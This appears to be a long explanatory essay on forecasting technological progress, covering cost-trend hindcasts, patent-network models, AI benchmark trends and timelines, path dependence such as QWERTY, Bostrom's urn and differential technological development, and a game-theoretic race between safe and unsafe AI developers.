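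Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They based each forecast on just five yearly changes, so that even short records could supply many tests. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as expected, probably because shocks come in runs, so that a bad year for costs tends to lead to another. The formula matched the results if 63% of each shock carried over into the next year's change. Farmer and Lafond chose that figure to fit the errors, and direct estimates from individual technologies average only about 25%, so the match in the overall size of the errors isn't independent evidence for the formula. Still, that single figure made the formula fit the data at horizons from 1 to 20 years.

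Solar modules show what this means in practice. They cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. For 2030, τ is 17, so the central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15. If shocks are independent, the standard deviation is

0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) = 0.76

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, or 1.49 on the logarithmic scale. That means dividing and multiplying $0.15 by 4.4. If shocks carry over, the standard deviation rises to 1.03 and the factor to 7.6. The same calculation for other years gives:

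| Year | Central forecast ($ per watt) | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, shocks carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.74 | 0.55–1.00 | 0.55–1.00 |
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.25–1.01 | 0.20–1.25 |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.10–0.87 | 0.07–1.26 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.03–0.67 | 0.02–1.13 |

Even after decades of falling prices, the forecast implied about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. It could still be useful, because it also implied that a rival technology that started at a third of solar's price and never improved would have a 50% chance of losing its price advantage within about 11 years.

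Fast-improving technologies are also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K is close to 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Nobody has a firm explanation for this pattern, but it suggests that forecasts for a technology improving as fast as AI should have wide ranges.

### What the hindcasts leave out

Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise for Wright's law on 51 of these technologies. They gave Wright's law an advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production, but it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. The two laws' forecast errors were usually similar in size and in the same direction.

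Cumulative production is very smooth. When production grows by 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production has only about a twentieth of the variance of the growth rate of yearly output. To learn how cost responds to production, we would need production to speed up and slow down a lot, and in these data it seldom does. To use Wright's law, a forecaster must also predict production. Farmer and Lafond mention that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its growth continued, but they warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. In 2024 solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of its energy.

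The choice of technologies is a more serious problem. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and removed 13, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole period. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to remove, so the test shows how well trends continue among technologies that turned out to improve. Much of the data also comes from published studies of experience curves, and people who write such studies may prefer products with clear trends.

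Other tests show errors in both directions. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years. The 2024 review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which both experts and formulas underestimated how fast costs would fall.

None of these formulas contains variation, selection or recombination, so their success is weak evidence for an evolutionary account of technology, though any such account must be compatible with it. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* also reports one analysis in which the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for interacting species, gave more accurate forecasts than Moore's law or S-shaped growth curves. The largest attempts to forecast from interactions between technologies use patent networks instead.

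### What links between technologies add

If inventions build on one another, a field should grow faster when the fields it draws on are growing fast. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, turned this into a forecast using almost ten million US patents in about 650 fields. In their model, long-run growth in field i is

gᵢ = aᵢ + β × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼgⱼ

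where aᵢ is the growth that comes from the field's own research effort and Wᵢⱼ is the share of its citations that go to field j. The number β measures how much the growth of existing knowledge, in the field itself and elsewhere, affects new growth. In the patent data, β is between 0.85 and 0.94, so these effects are strong.

In an example with β = 0.5, one field's own research contributes 1% a year to its growth and another's contributes 2.5%. If each field cites only its own patents, they grow at 2% and 5% a year. If each divides its citations equally between the two fields, they grow at 2.75% and 4.25%, because the slow field gains from the fast one and holds it back. If the slow field's own contribution then doubles to 2%, its growth rises to 4.25%, and the other field's rises to 4.75% without any extra research of its own.

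Pichler and colleagues estimated the model on data up to 2002 and forecast the number of patents in each field for every year from 2003 to 2017. They compared these forecasts with standard time-series forecasts that treat each field separately. Including the links between fields made the average error about 20 percentage points smaller. For example, if the standard forecast missed the true number by 60%, an improvement of this size would reduce the miss to 40%. The improvement was 28 points when the model was also given the actual future growth of neighbouring fields, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

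When the forecasts used no knowledge of the future, the links improved them on average in 63% of fields. The improvement was statistically significant in 41%, but in 18% the links made forecasts significantly worse. All the forecasts start from the same year, so this is closer to one long test than to fifteen separate ones.

In *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023) studied 6.5 million US patents. They found that a burst of invention in neighbouring fields has an effect fairly quickly, while stronger links between fields have a slower but longer-lasting effect.

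Patent counts are a poor substitute for performance, however, because a field can produce many patents without its products getting much better. Singh and colleagues address performance directly. They divided US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 technologies and measured how central each technology's patents were in the network of citations. A central patent lies on many of the paths that connect earlier inventions to later ones. They then used 30 technologies with known rates of improvement to fit a formula:

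k = e^(6.217X − 4.974)

Here k is the yearly rate of improvement and X is average centrality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full formula includes a small statistical correction. An X of 0.5 gives about 15% a year and an X of 0.7 gives about 54%.

By this method, more than 80% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year. The estimates range from 1.9% for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to 228.8% for managing computer networks, and the twenty fastest-improving technologies all involve software. The number of patents in a technology explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates, so heavily researched technologies don't necessarily improve quickly.

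In earlier work on the 30 technologies, centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, so it accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation. The fit is strong, but the highest estimates are probably the least reliable. Basnet and Magee's 27 technologies, which come from much the same data, improved by between 3% and 65% a year, so an estimate of 228.8% is far above the range in which anyone has checked the formula. Most software also lacks a long performance record to compare with the estimates.

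Links therefore seem most useful when a technology has no performance record to extend. They also improve forecasts of patenting in most fields. Neither study shows that adding links to a plain cost trend improves cost forecasts.

### A faster trend in AI?

The nearest thing AI has to a long performance record is the history of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. We can compare some of the records in Epoch AI's table with a line that starts at GPT-5 and rises at that rate:

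| Date | Model | Score | Line rising 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 154.8 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 161.7 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.6 |

The last score comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, which gives the previous record as 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record stayed close to the line until June, then rose at about 27 points a year and was roughly five months ahead of it by November.

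Under the random walk model, this apparent break in the trend could be chance. The table of records has eight entries, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If we estimate the drift and the size of the shocks from them, the central forecast for 9 November is about 169 and the 95% range extends up to about 177, so 174 is high but within the range. A miss at least this large, in either direction, would happen about one time in six without any change in the underlying trend. The calculation is rough, because eight scores are very few and record scores can never decrease. With so little data, a real acceleration would also be hard to distinguish from luck.

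An error in measuring one model is a less likely explanation, because two companies reached roughly the same level at about the same time, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matching Claude Fable 5.2 by 17 November. METR's assessment of Anthropic is also evidence of a real change, although it relies partly on a version of the same index.

### Why a benchmark has no natural unit

Solar module prices are measured in dollars per watt, a unit that means the same thing at any price. A fall from $10 to $5 per watt and a later fall from $1 to $0.50 are both halvings, so we can ask whether the second took longer. Costs are imperfect measures, since a television today is much better than one from 1960. Points on a benchmark index are even harder to compare, because the people who build the index choose its scale.

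A common way to merge tests is to give each model an ability C and each task a difficulty D, so that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(D − C))

We could equally well measure ability as A = e^C and difficulty as B = e^D. The formula then becomes

p = A / (A + B)

Both versions predict the same result on every test. But if C rises by a constant amount each year, A rises by a constant percentage, so the same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. We can't determine from test results alone which description is right. A sudden change of slope would show on both scales, but a gradual acceleration on one might be steady progress on the other.

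Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.00 in one table and 162.48 in another, while GPT-5 has exactly 150 in both. The difference amounts to more than a month of progress at the earlier rate. The first table also lists an uncertainty range of about eleven points for the Claude Fable 5 score.

Benchmark saturation also makes AI progress harder to forecast. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and its top tier was meant to last for years. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on this tier in early 2026 and that Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

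No score on this test can exceed 100%, so progress charted in percentages looks like a sudden leap followed by a standstill, and the standstill is an artefact of that limit. The formula above converts the rise from 10% to 88% into a gain of 4.2 units of ability, and the rise from 88% to 97.6% into a further 1.7. It gives no finite value for a perfect score, because a model that solves every problem might be slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

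An index can get round this by adding harder tests as old ones saturate. The best models' scores then depend heavily on a few recent tests, and a different choice of tests could change the slope for those models, which is the part forecasters most want to know. If the new tests mainly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, the index may also rise faster than ability at other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

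Measures in real units, such as dollars or hours, avoid some of these problems because the units keep their meaning as models improve. Researchers can track the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test, or the time a skilled person needs for the hardest tasks an AI system can complete. A fixed score is useful only while the test remains informative.

### Forecasts of 2027 and 2050

Published AI timelines go well beyond extrapolating a benchmark trend. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts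 at virtually all tasks before 2028.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives much later dates for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records on questions that resolve fairly soon.

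Part of the gap may come from timing, since the panel answered in April and May, before the November index scores and the METR assessment. Different definitions explain less of the gap than one might expect. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower milestone than the panel's, but the AI Futures Project also sees a substantial chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is about as demanding as the panel's milestone.

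The deeper disagreement seems to be about how much AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, and its dates make sense if each generation of models speeds up the development of the next. The panel's medians don't show how its members reasoned, but a date near 2050 would be strange if they expected AI research to accelerate sharply in 2027 without being limited by computing power or experiments.

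The date of the panel's milestone also depends on how far success spreads, because the milestone covers every non-physical occupation and is reached only when people no longer do better in any of them. Forecasters who expect automated researchers to solve the remaining problems quickly will put the two milestones close together, while those who think each occupation needs its own data, tools and practical experience will put them many years apart.

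Hindcasts can't settle this. The index trend of 14 points a year rests on about two years of data, and 2050 is 24 years away. In the random-walk formula, where τ is the forecast horizon and m is the years of data, future shocks contribute τ = 24 to the variance and uncertainty about the rate of progress contributes τ²/m = 288, twelve times as much. The formula also leaves open what index score would correspond to either milestone. A forecast for 2027 avoids the long horizon, but it depends on the rate rising, while the formula assumes a constant rate.

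### Breaks, new abilities and harm

Researchers have tested forecasts of how fast existing technologies get cheaper, over periods of up to about 20 years. The rate changed for some of those technologies, and the resulting errors partly explain why the forecast ranges are so wide. But the formulas don't predict when a change will come. Nagy and colleagues point out that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law may be a good approximation only for shorter ones. Someone who extrapolated from a short record would have underestimated how fast computers would improve, and the same could be true of AI.

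New kinds of ability are even harder to forecast. A watt of solar power was the same thing in 1980 as in 2013, so its price can be tracked over time. No such series exists for something that AI can't yet do. The patent models have a similar limitation because Pichler and colleagues use a fixed list of fields from the latest classification. Their test therefore starts with fields that a forecaster in 2002 might not have known about, and the models can't predict the appearance of new ones.

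Forecasts of harm have no comparable test, and nuclear power shows why a cost trend is a poor guide to harm. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose by a factor of two or three, while for several decades experts' forecasts were too low by about a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer has affected the cost of coal and nuclear power. The dangers of a technology can therefore change its trend. But nuclear power is one of the 13 technologies they removed before testing, so we can learn little from the hindcasts about such cases. A forecast that extends AI benchmark scores also leaves out accidents and the laws and delays that might follow them.

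## How far could technology have taken another path?

Forecasters can often extrapolate the trend in a technology's cost, but they can seldom use it to predict which design will win. Some features of technology may be close to inevitable while others depend on accidents, and anyone who wants to steer a technology needs to know which is which. The evidence suggests that accidents affect the design and timing of technologies much more than they affect which abilities people eventually gain.

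### How early accidents can decide the outcome

A Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is put back with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red equals the current share of red balls, so drawing a colour makes it more likely to be drawn next time. *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) shows that after any number of draws, every possible number of red balls is equally likely. Yet each run settles on its own share of red balls, perhaps 12% in one run and 70% in the next.

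The early draws largely determine that share. If the first ball is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority. In an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour, a single draw has little effect, and red's final share has about a 95% chance of falling between 43% and 57%.

Technologies can behave in a similar way if they have increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Makers may learn from experience, or users may benefit from having the same equipment as everyone else. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled two such technologies, A and B. (Economists usually cite the later version, by Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.) Buyers arrive in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A buyer who prefers B by an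 amount p will still choose A once

r(n_A − n_B) > p

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r is the value that each one adds.

Suppose that p is 5 for both groups and r is 1. At first everyone follows their own taste, so the lead moves up and down at random, as in coin tossing. It takes 36 purchases on average for one technology to get six adopters ahead. From then on, both groups buy that technology and its lead keeps growing. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but could only guess which one.

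The worse technology can win even without chance events. Suppose all buyers are alike, and that A is worth 10 + n and B is worth 9 + 2n, where n is the number of people who already use it. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone else. After ten purchases A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 29 if the same ten people had bought it. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 to the first buyer would have led everyone to choose B. After a hundred purchases of A, it would take a subsidy of more than 101 to persuade just the next buyer to choose B.

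All this depends on strong feedback. In Arthur's model, technologies can share the market if the benefits of adoption level off. They also share it if adoption raises costs, as when power companies run out of good sites for dams. A small change to the urn's rule can even remove the lasting effect of early draws. If each draw adds two balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, a theorem that Mailler describes shows that the share of red always tends to a half, even if the urn starts with a million red balls and one black one. So early accidents may have no lasting effect on a market if enough buyers choose for reasons unrelated to popularity.

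### The dispute over QWERTY

The standard example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made its history famous among economists. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of his machine to stop its typebars (the metal arms that carry the letters) from jamming. Remington, the arms maker, took on its manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without typebars were appearing.

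Then people began to type by touch, and they learned on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices bought the keyboard that typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. Manufacturers could change a keyboard's layout cheaply, but trained typists could not easily relearn. By about 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars were also offering QWERTY.

David calls QWERTY the wrong system, partly because of US Navy experiments in the 1940s with a layout by August Dvorak. Faster typing on that layout was supposed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason magazine, describes flaws in the Navy study. Typists who switched to Dvorak's layout sped up by 75%, compared with 28% for those who had further training on QWERTY.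 But the study measured the two groups' speeds differently, which cut the QWERTY group's reported gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

A more careful test for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, favored QWERTY. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the new layout as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of similar skill. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the government announced the experiment in January 1956 and decided within months to keep QWERTY.

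Dvorak's layout may still be slightly better. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, cites three studies that put it 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% ahead of QWERTY, and argues that in a competitive market even a small advantage should win unless something blocks it. The cost of retraining could be such an obstacle. If it exceeds the benefit, today's typists are right to keep QWERTY, even if people starting from scratch would choose another layout. David later acknowledged that the economic importance of path dependence is hard to measure, because doing so means comparing what happened with a history that never did.

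It is easier to check whether the layout itself was an accident. The typebars hung in a ring, and neighbours tended to jam if the typist struck them in quick succession. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report a count from Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. Neighbouring typebars would have followed each other 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine.

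In 2011 Kay treated QWERTY's excellent fit to the early typewriter as compatible with path dependence, while Galbraith and Kay use the same fit to argue that QWERTY is a poor example of it. Kay's earlier view is more convincing, because the layout solved a problem that disappeared within a few decades, yet people still use it. If accident played a part, it was that touch typing spread while Remington was ahead. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt even this, because typists on the rival Caligraph were also setting speed records in the late 1880s. The known slowdown from QWERTY is at most a few per cent of typing speed, so the layout is better evidence that early choices persist than that they do much harm.

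### Did chips choose the winning ideas in AI?

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks are the main example. Researchers had worked out most of the components by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to show what such networks could do. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed largely for video games, turned out to be good at the arithmetic these networks require. SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, contrasts two projects from 2012. DistBelief used tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores, while AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep-learning boom, used two GPUs.

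The success of GPUs created feedback like that in Arthur's model. Chip makers designed new products around the matrix multiplications that neural networks need, which made other approaches relatively expensive to try. Researchers' habits can add to the effect. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how a popular type of model attracts more tuning, which raises its scores and makes it more popular still. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built for Transformers, the design behind most large language models, could hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right.

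Hooker's term "lottery" exaggerates the role of luck now that companies design chips for AI. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would also help create a market for those chips. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) argues against Hooker's picture on other grounds, attributing most of the differences between deep networks and brains to the constraints of their hardware. If that is right, hardware strongly shapes what a successful design looks like, but very different hardware can still support similar abilities.

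Most of Hooker's historical cases are delays. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837, but had trouble making parts with the necessary precision. Other people rediscovered its main ideas about a century later. Historians would find it much harder to notice an idea that unsuitable hardware had shut out permanently, so we can't tell from the known cases how common permanent losses are.

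### When several people make the same discovery

The return of Babbage's ideas is also evidence for convergence, the view that different histories lead to much the same technologies. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Examples include calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). The mathematics of path dependence is another example. According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), three groups, including Arthur and two colleagues in 1983, independently discovered a general version of the urn model.

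If inventions come from the adjacent possible, such coincidences are to be expected, since many people have access to the same components. But they don't mean that each discovery was inevitable. The sociologist Robert Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price compared these figures with a game of chance. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples, about 184 apples should be grabbed by two people, 61 by three and 15 by four.

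About 368 apples would have no hand on them. If science worked like this and one discoverer were removed, someone else would still make the same discovery about 63% of the time, and the other 37% of discoveries would have to wait. Price chose the numbers of people and apples to fit the data, so the match doesn't prove that discovery is random, but it shows that hundreds of coincidences are compatible with a large role for luck.

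Bell and Gray's race to the telephone suggests that neither inventor was indispensable. But both knew the telegraph and worked in the same country at the same time, so their race is much weaker evidence that a society with a different history would have built telephones.

### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom states a strong form of convergence in *Superintelligence* (2014). His technological completion conjecture is that if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" will be obtained.

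The conjecture assumes that development continues, so it would not apply after a catastrophe or a permanent halt to research. It also concerns basic capabilities, such as fast writing, so the survival of one keyboard is not a counterexample. And it gives no date, so no missing capability can refute it while research continues. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suggests that public opposition has stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. A defender of the conjecture can fairly reply that they may still arrive, but this makes the conjecture a poor guide to what will happen within any particular century.

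The futurist John Smart proposes a "95/5 rule", under which about 95% of change in complex systems is unpredictable and about 5% is predictable in the way an embryo's development is. His evidence comes mainly from biology, where a small, strongly conserved set of genes guides development and features such as eyes have evolved many times.

These observations support the claim that some change is predictable, but not the figure of 5% for technology. Nobody has a complete list of technological changes, and any percentage would depend on how finely we divided them. For example, the fall in solar prices was roughly predictable, but thousands of details of the panels were not. Hindcasts of cost trends are better evidence, although they mostly cover technologies that turned out to improve.

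### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom argues that steering technology can be worthwhile even if someone will eventually develop every important capability, because it also matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what setting. In 2002 he proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies.

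Suppose a dangerous technology brings a 2% chance of catastrophe each year until a defence exists. If the defence comes ten years later, the total risk is about 18%. Delaying the dangerous technology by five years, or speeding up the defence by five, reduces the risk to just under 10%. If the defence comes first, the risk disappears. In each case both technologies still arrive, as the conjecture requires.

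If path dependence is strong, people may be able to change which technologies end up in use, as well as the order in which they arrive. Arthur's model implies that this is easiest at the start, but people know least then about which technology will turn out better. In the example with A and B, a government would have had to know that B gains twice as much from each new user before anyone had used B. Competition between firms and states may narrow the choice further.

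Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) concerns technologies so dangerous that present institutions could not cope with them. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls bring both benefit and harm, and a black ball by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. As an example of a black ball, Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials.

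Nick Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve global cooperation problems, and some people would cause mass destruction if they could.

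Small risks accumulate with repeated draws from the urn. If each invention had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing none would be 37% after 1,000 inventions and less than 1% after 5,000.

### Inventions that change the setting for the next

Each draw from a Pólya urn changes the odds of the next, whereas the balls in Bostrom's urn seem to have fixed colours. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, objects that inventions are not independent draws, because many people invent at once and each invention changes the conditions for later ones. Cars, for instance, changed courtship as well as transport, because young couples could get away from their neighbours.

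Manheim prefers to picture societies moving through a many-dimensional space of possible technologies, with attractors in place of the coloured balls. In mathematics, an attractor is a state or set of states that a system tends towards from many starting points. Manheim uses the term more loosely, for regions of the space that change where a society is likely to go next.

Most inventions barely alter the path, but some open up several very different ones. Machine vision and large databases, for example, make a stable dictatorship easier to achieve but not inevitable. A few inventions could lead to an end state such as extinction or permanent dictatorship, and these take the place of the black balls in Bostrom's urn model. The speed of change also matters, because people need time to develop rules and habits of cooperation that suit the new conditions.

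The objection works better against the urn than against Bostrom's hypothesis. The hypothesis already makes the danger depend on institutions, since a black ball is dangerous "by default", and differential technological development assumes that one invention can make another safer. Still, the choice of picture affects what people think they can do. With an urn, they can only stop drawing or prepare for the worst ball, but in a landscape they might also change direction. Manheim's landscape is also an analogy, because he gives no equations and no way to locate an attractor before reaching it.

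*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives more concrete examples. A pathogen that devastates one population may be harmless to another that is immune, and the effect of a missile shield depends on whether it arrives before or after many countries have long-range missiles. Nielsen also considers dangers that no defence could stop in any setting. Changing the order in which technologies arrive wouldn't help with these, and the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them.

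### Can people tell safe technologies from dangerous ones?

Differential technological development requires someone to decide what to speed up and what to slow down. Nielsen doubts that people can usually make that decision for new technologies, because the same technology can both protect and harm. A missile shield protects cities, but it could also tempt its owner to strike first by reducing the fear of retaliation. Geoengineering might limit climate change, but it might also disrupt the Indian monsoon. Even a vaccine could help an attacker who vaccinates only their own side before releasing a disease.

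Judgements about which technologies are protective can change greatly. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, despite its dangers, because it could reduce other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, although he thinks it at least plausible that such systems will be essential for developing other defences.

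Nielsen accepts that the sorting is often easy for existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials. For new ones, he recommends regular reassessment and independent judgements from people with different backgrounds. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues had already suggested a more precise method, sorting technologies by whether they make another technology safer, defend against its harms or replace it. It is much easier to check whether a particular vaccine protects against a particular virus than to decide whether vaccines in general are safe. But this method doesn't settle the case of the missile shield, because the shield's effect depends on how a rival responds.

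AI that finds flaws in software is just as hard to classify, since it can help defenders repair the flaws and attackers exploit them. Developers can still influence which happens first by giving defenders early access. To do that, they have to judge who the defenders are, but not whether the technology as a whole is safe or dangerous.

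## Does competition between firms and states decide what gets built?

People can delay a dangerous technology, or build a defence first, only if they can hold back without losing too much to competitors. A firm that turns down a profitable technology may lose its customers to one that adopts it, and a state that turns down a weapon may lose a war. The variants here are organisations and their strategies, and competition selects among them. Competition can produce results that nearly every competitor dislikes, but in the available models this depends on details such as how soon the race ends and whether the runner-up gets anything.

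### Adopt it or be displaced

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own path and society adapts to it. Many historians reject it because when they look closely at almost any invention, they find people making choices. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that both sides can be right, depending on the scale. People's choices matter a great deal in one workshop or one decade, but competition may cancel most of them out over centuries and across continents.

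In what Dafoe calls military–economic adaptationism, societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves, and some of these make a society richer or better at war. Its neighbours then copy it, fall under its control or decline. In the end almost everyone uses the technology, including people who would have preferred a world without it.

Competition decides what gets built only if rivals are strong enough to punish a society that falls behind, the technology helps in war or trade, and selection has time to act. Many useful technologies don't help in war or trade. China's experience with guns shows what happens when rivals are weak. *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), Imperial & Global Forum's review of Tonio Andrade's book of the same name, says that a century of warfare drove improvements in European guns, while China, after a long period of relative peace, had made no such improvements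 by the Opium Wars.

China then did what the theory predicts, building shipyards, an armoured steam fleet and better rifles. It still lost badly to Japan in 1894–95, and Andrade blames its political institutions rather than its technology. Both countries had faced the same kind of foreign threat. Haym and Motin, in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, start from this contrast and argue that states differ in their ability to modernise. The difference would have been hard to predict, since in 1800 China's government was more centralised than Japan's. Competition put pressure on both states but didn't determine how either responded.

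*No True Scotland*, an essay on technological history, grants that farming states tended to outcompete their pastoralist neighbours, but gives counterexamples. The Sea Peoples overcame more technologically advanced societies at the end of the Bronze Age, and some peoples without central bureaucracies outlasted neighbouring empires. Complex supply chains also left some states more exposed to ecological shocks. The essay also warns of survivorship bias. If we call a technology advantageous because the societies that used it survived, it is true by definition that competition favours advantageous technologies. A fair test would measure the advantage before the outcome is known.

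### The replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory makes this kind of selection precise. Each member of a population follows a strategy, and its payoff depends on the strategies of those it meets. Strategies with above-average payoffs become more common, because others copy them or because their users grow. The replicator equation is the standard formula:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's average payoff, which serves as its fitness, and f̄ is the population's average payoff. Suppose 10% of firms use a strategy that earns 3 while the rest earn 2. The average payoff is 2.1, so the better strategy's share initially grows at a rate of (3 − 2.1) × 10%, or 9 percentage points per unit of time. In terms of Price's equation, this is selection with perfect copying and no learning.

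Selection can lower the average payoff because payoffs can change as a strategy spreads. A strategy may beat its rivals in every encounter and still leave everyone worse off once they all use it. If payoffs were fixed, selection would always raise the average.

### A race between safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to AI. Two developers race to complete W steps and win a prize B. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays for precautions. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and completes s steps per round, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. The developers also share a small income from their products each round. An unsafe developer loses its share in any round when others discover that it is unsafe.

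The table uses one of their sets of numbers. The prize is 10,000, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, and the risk of disaster is 60%. Product income is 4 per round, precautions cost 1, and others notice unsafe work half the time. The entries are average payoffs per round:

| Developer and rival | Race of 100 steps | Race of 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| Safe against unsafe | 1.8 | 1.8 |
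| Unsafe against safe | 60.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 30.6 | 0.6 |

An unsafe developer finishes 100 steps in about 67 rounds, so the prize is worth 150 per round. Product income adds 1.2, and multiplying the total by the 40% chance of avoiding disaster gives 60.5.

In the short race, a developer earns more by developing unsafely whatever its rival does: 60.5 instead of 51.0 against a safe rival, and 30.6 instead of 1.8 against an unsafe one. So unsafe development takes over, and each developer ends up with 30.6 when both could have had 51.0. In the long race, which differs only in length, the prize is worth just a hundredth of a unit per round, so product income matters more and a developer earns more by being safe against either rival.

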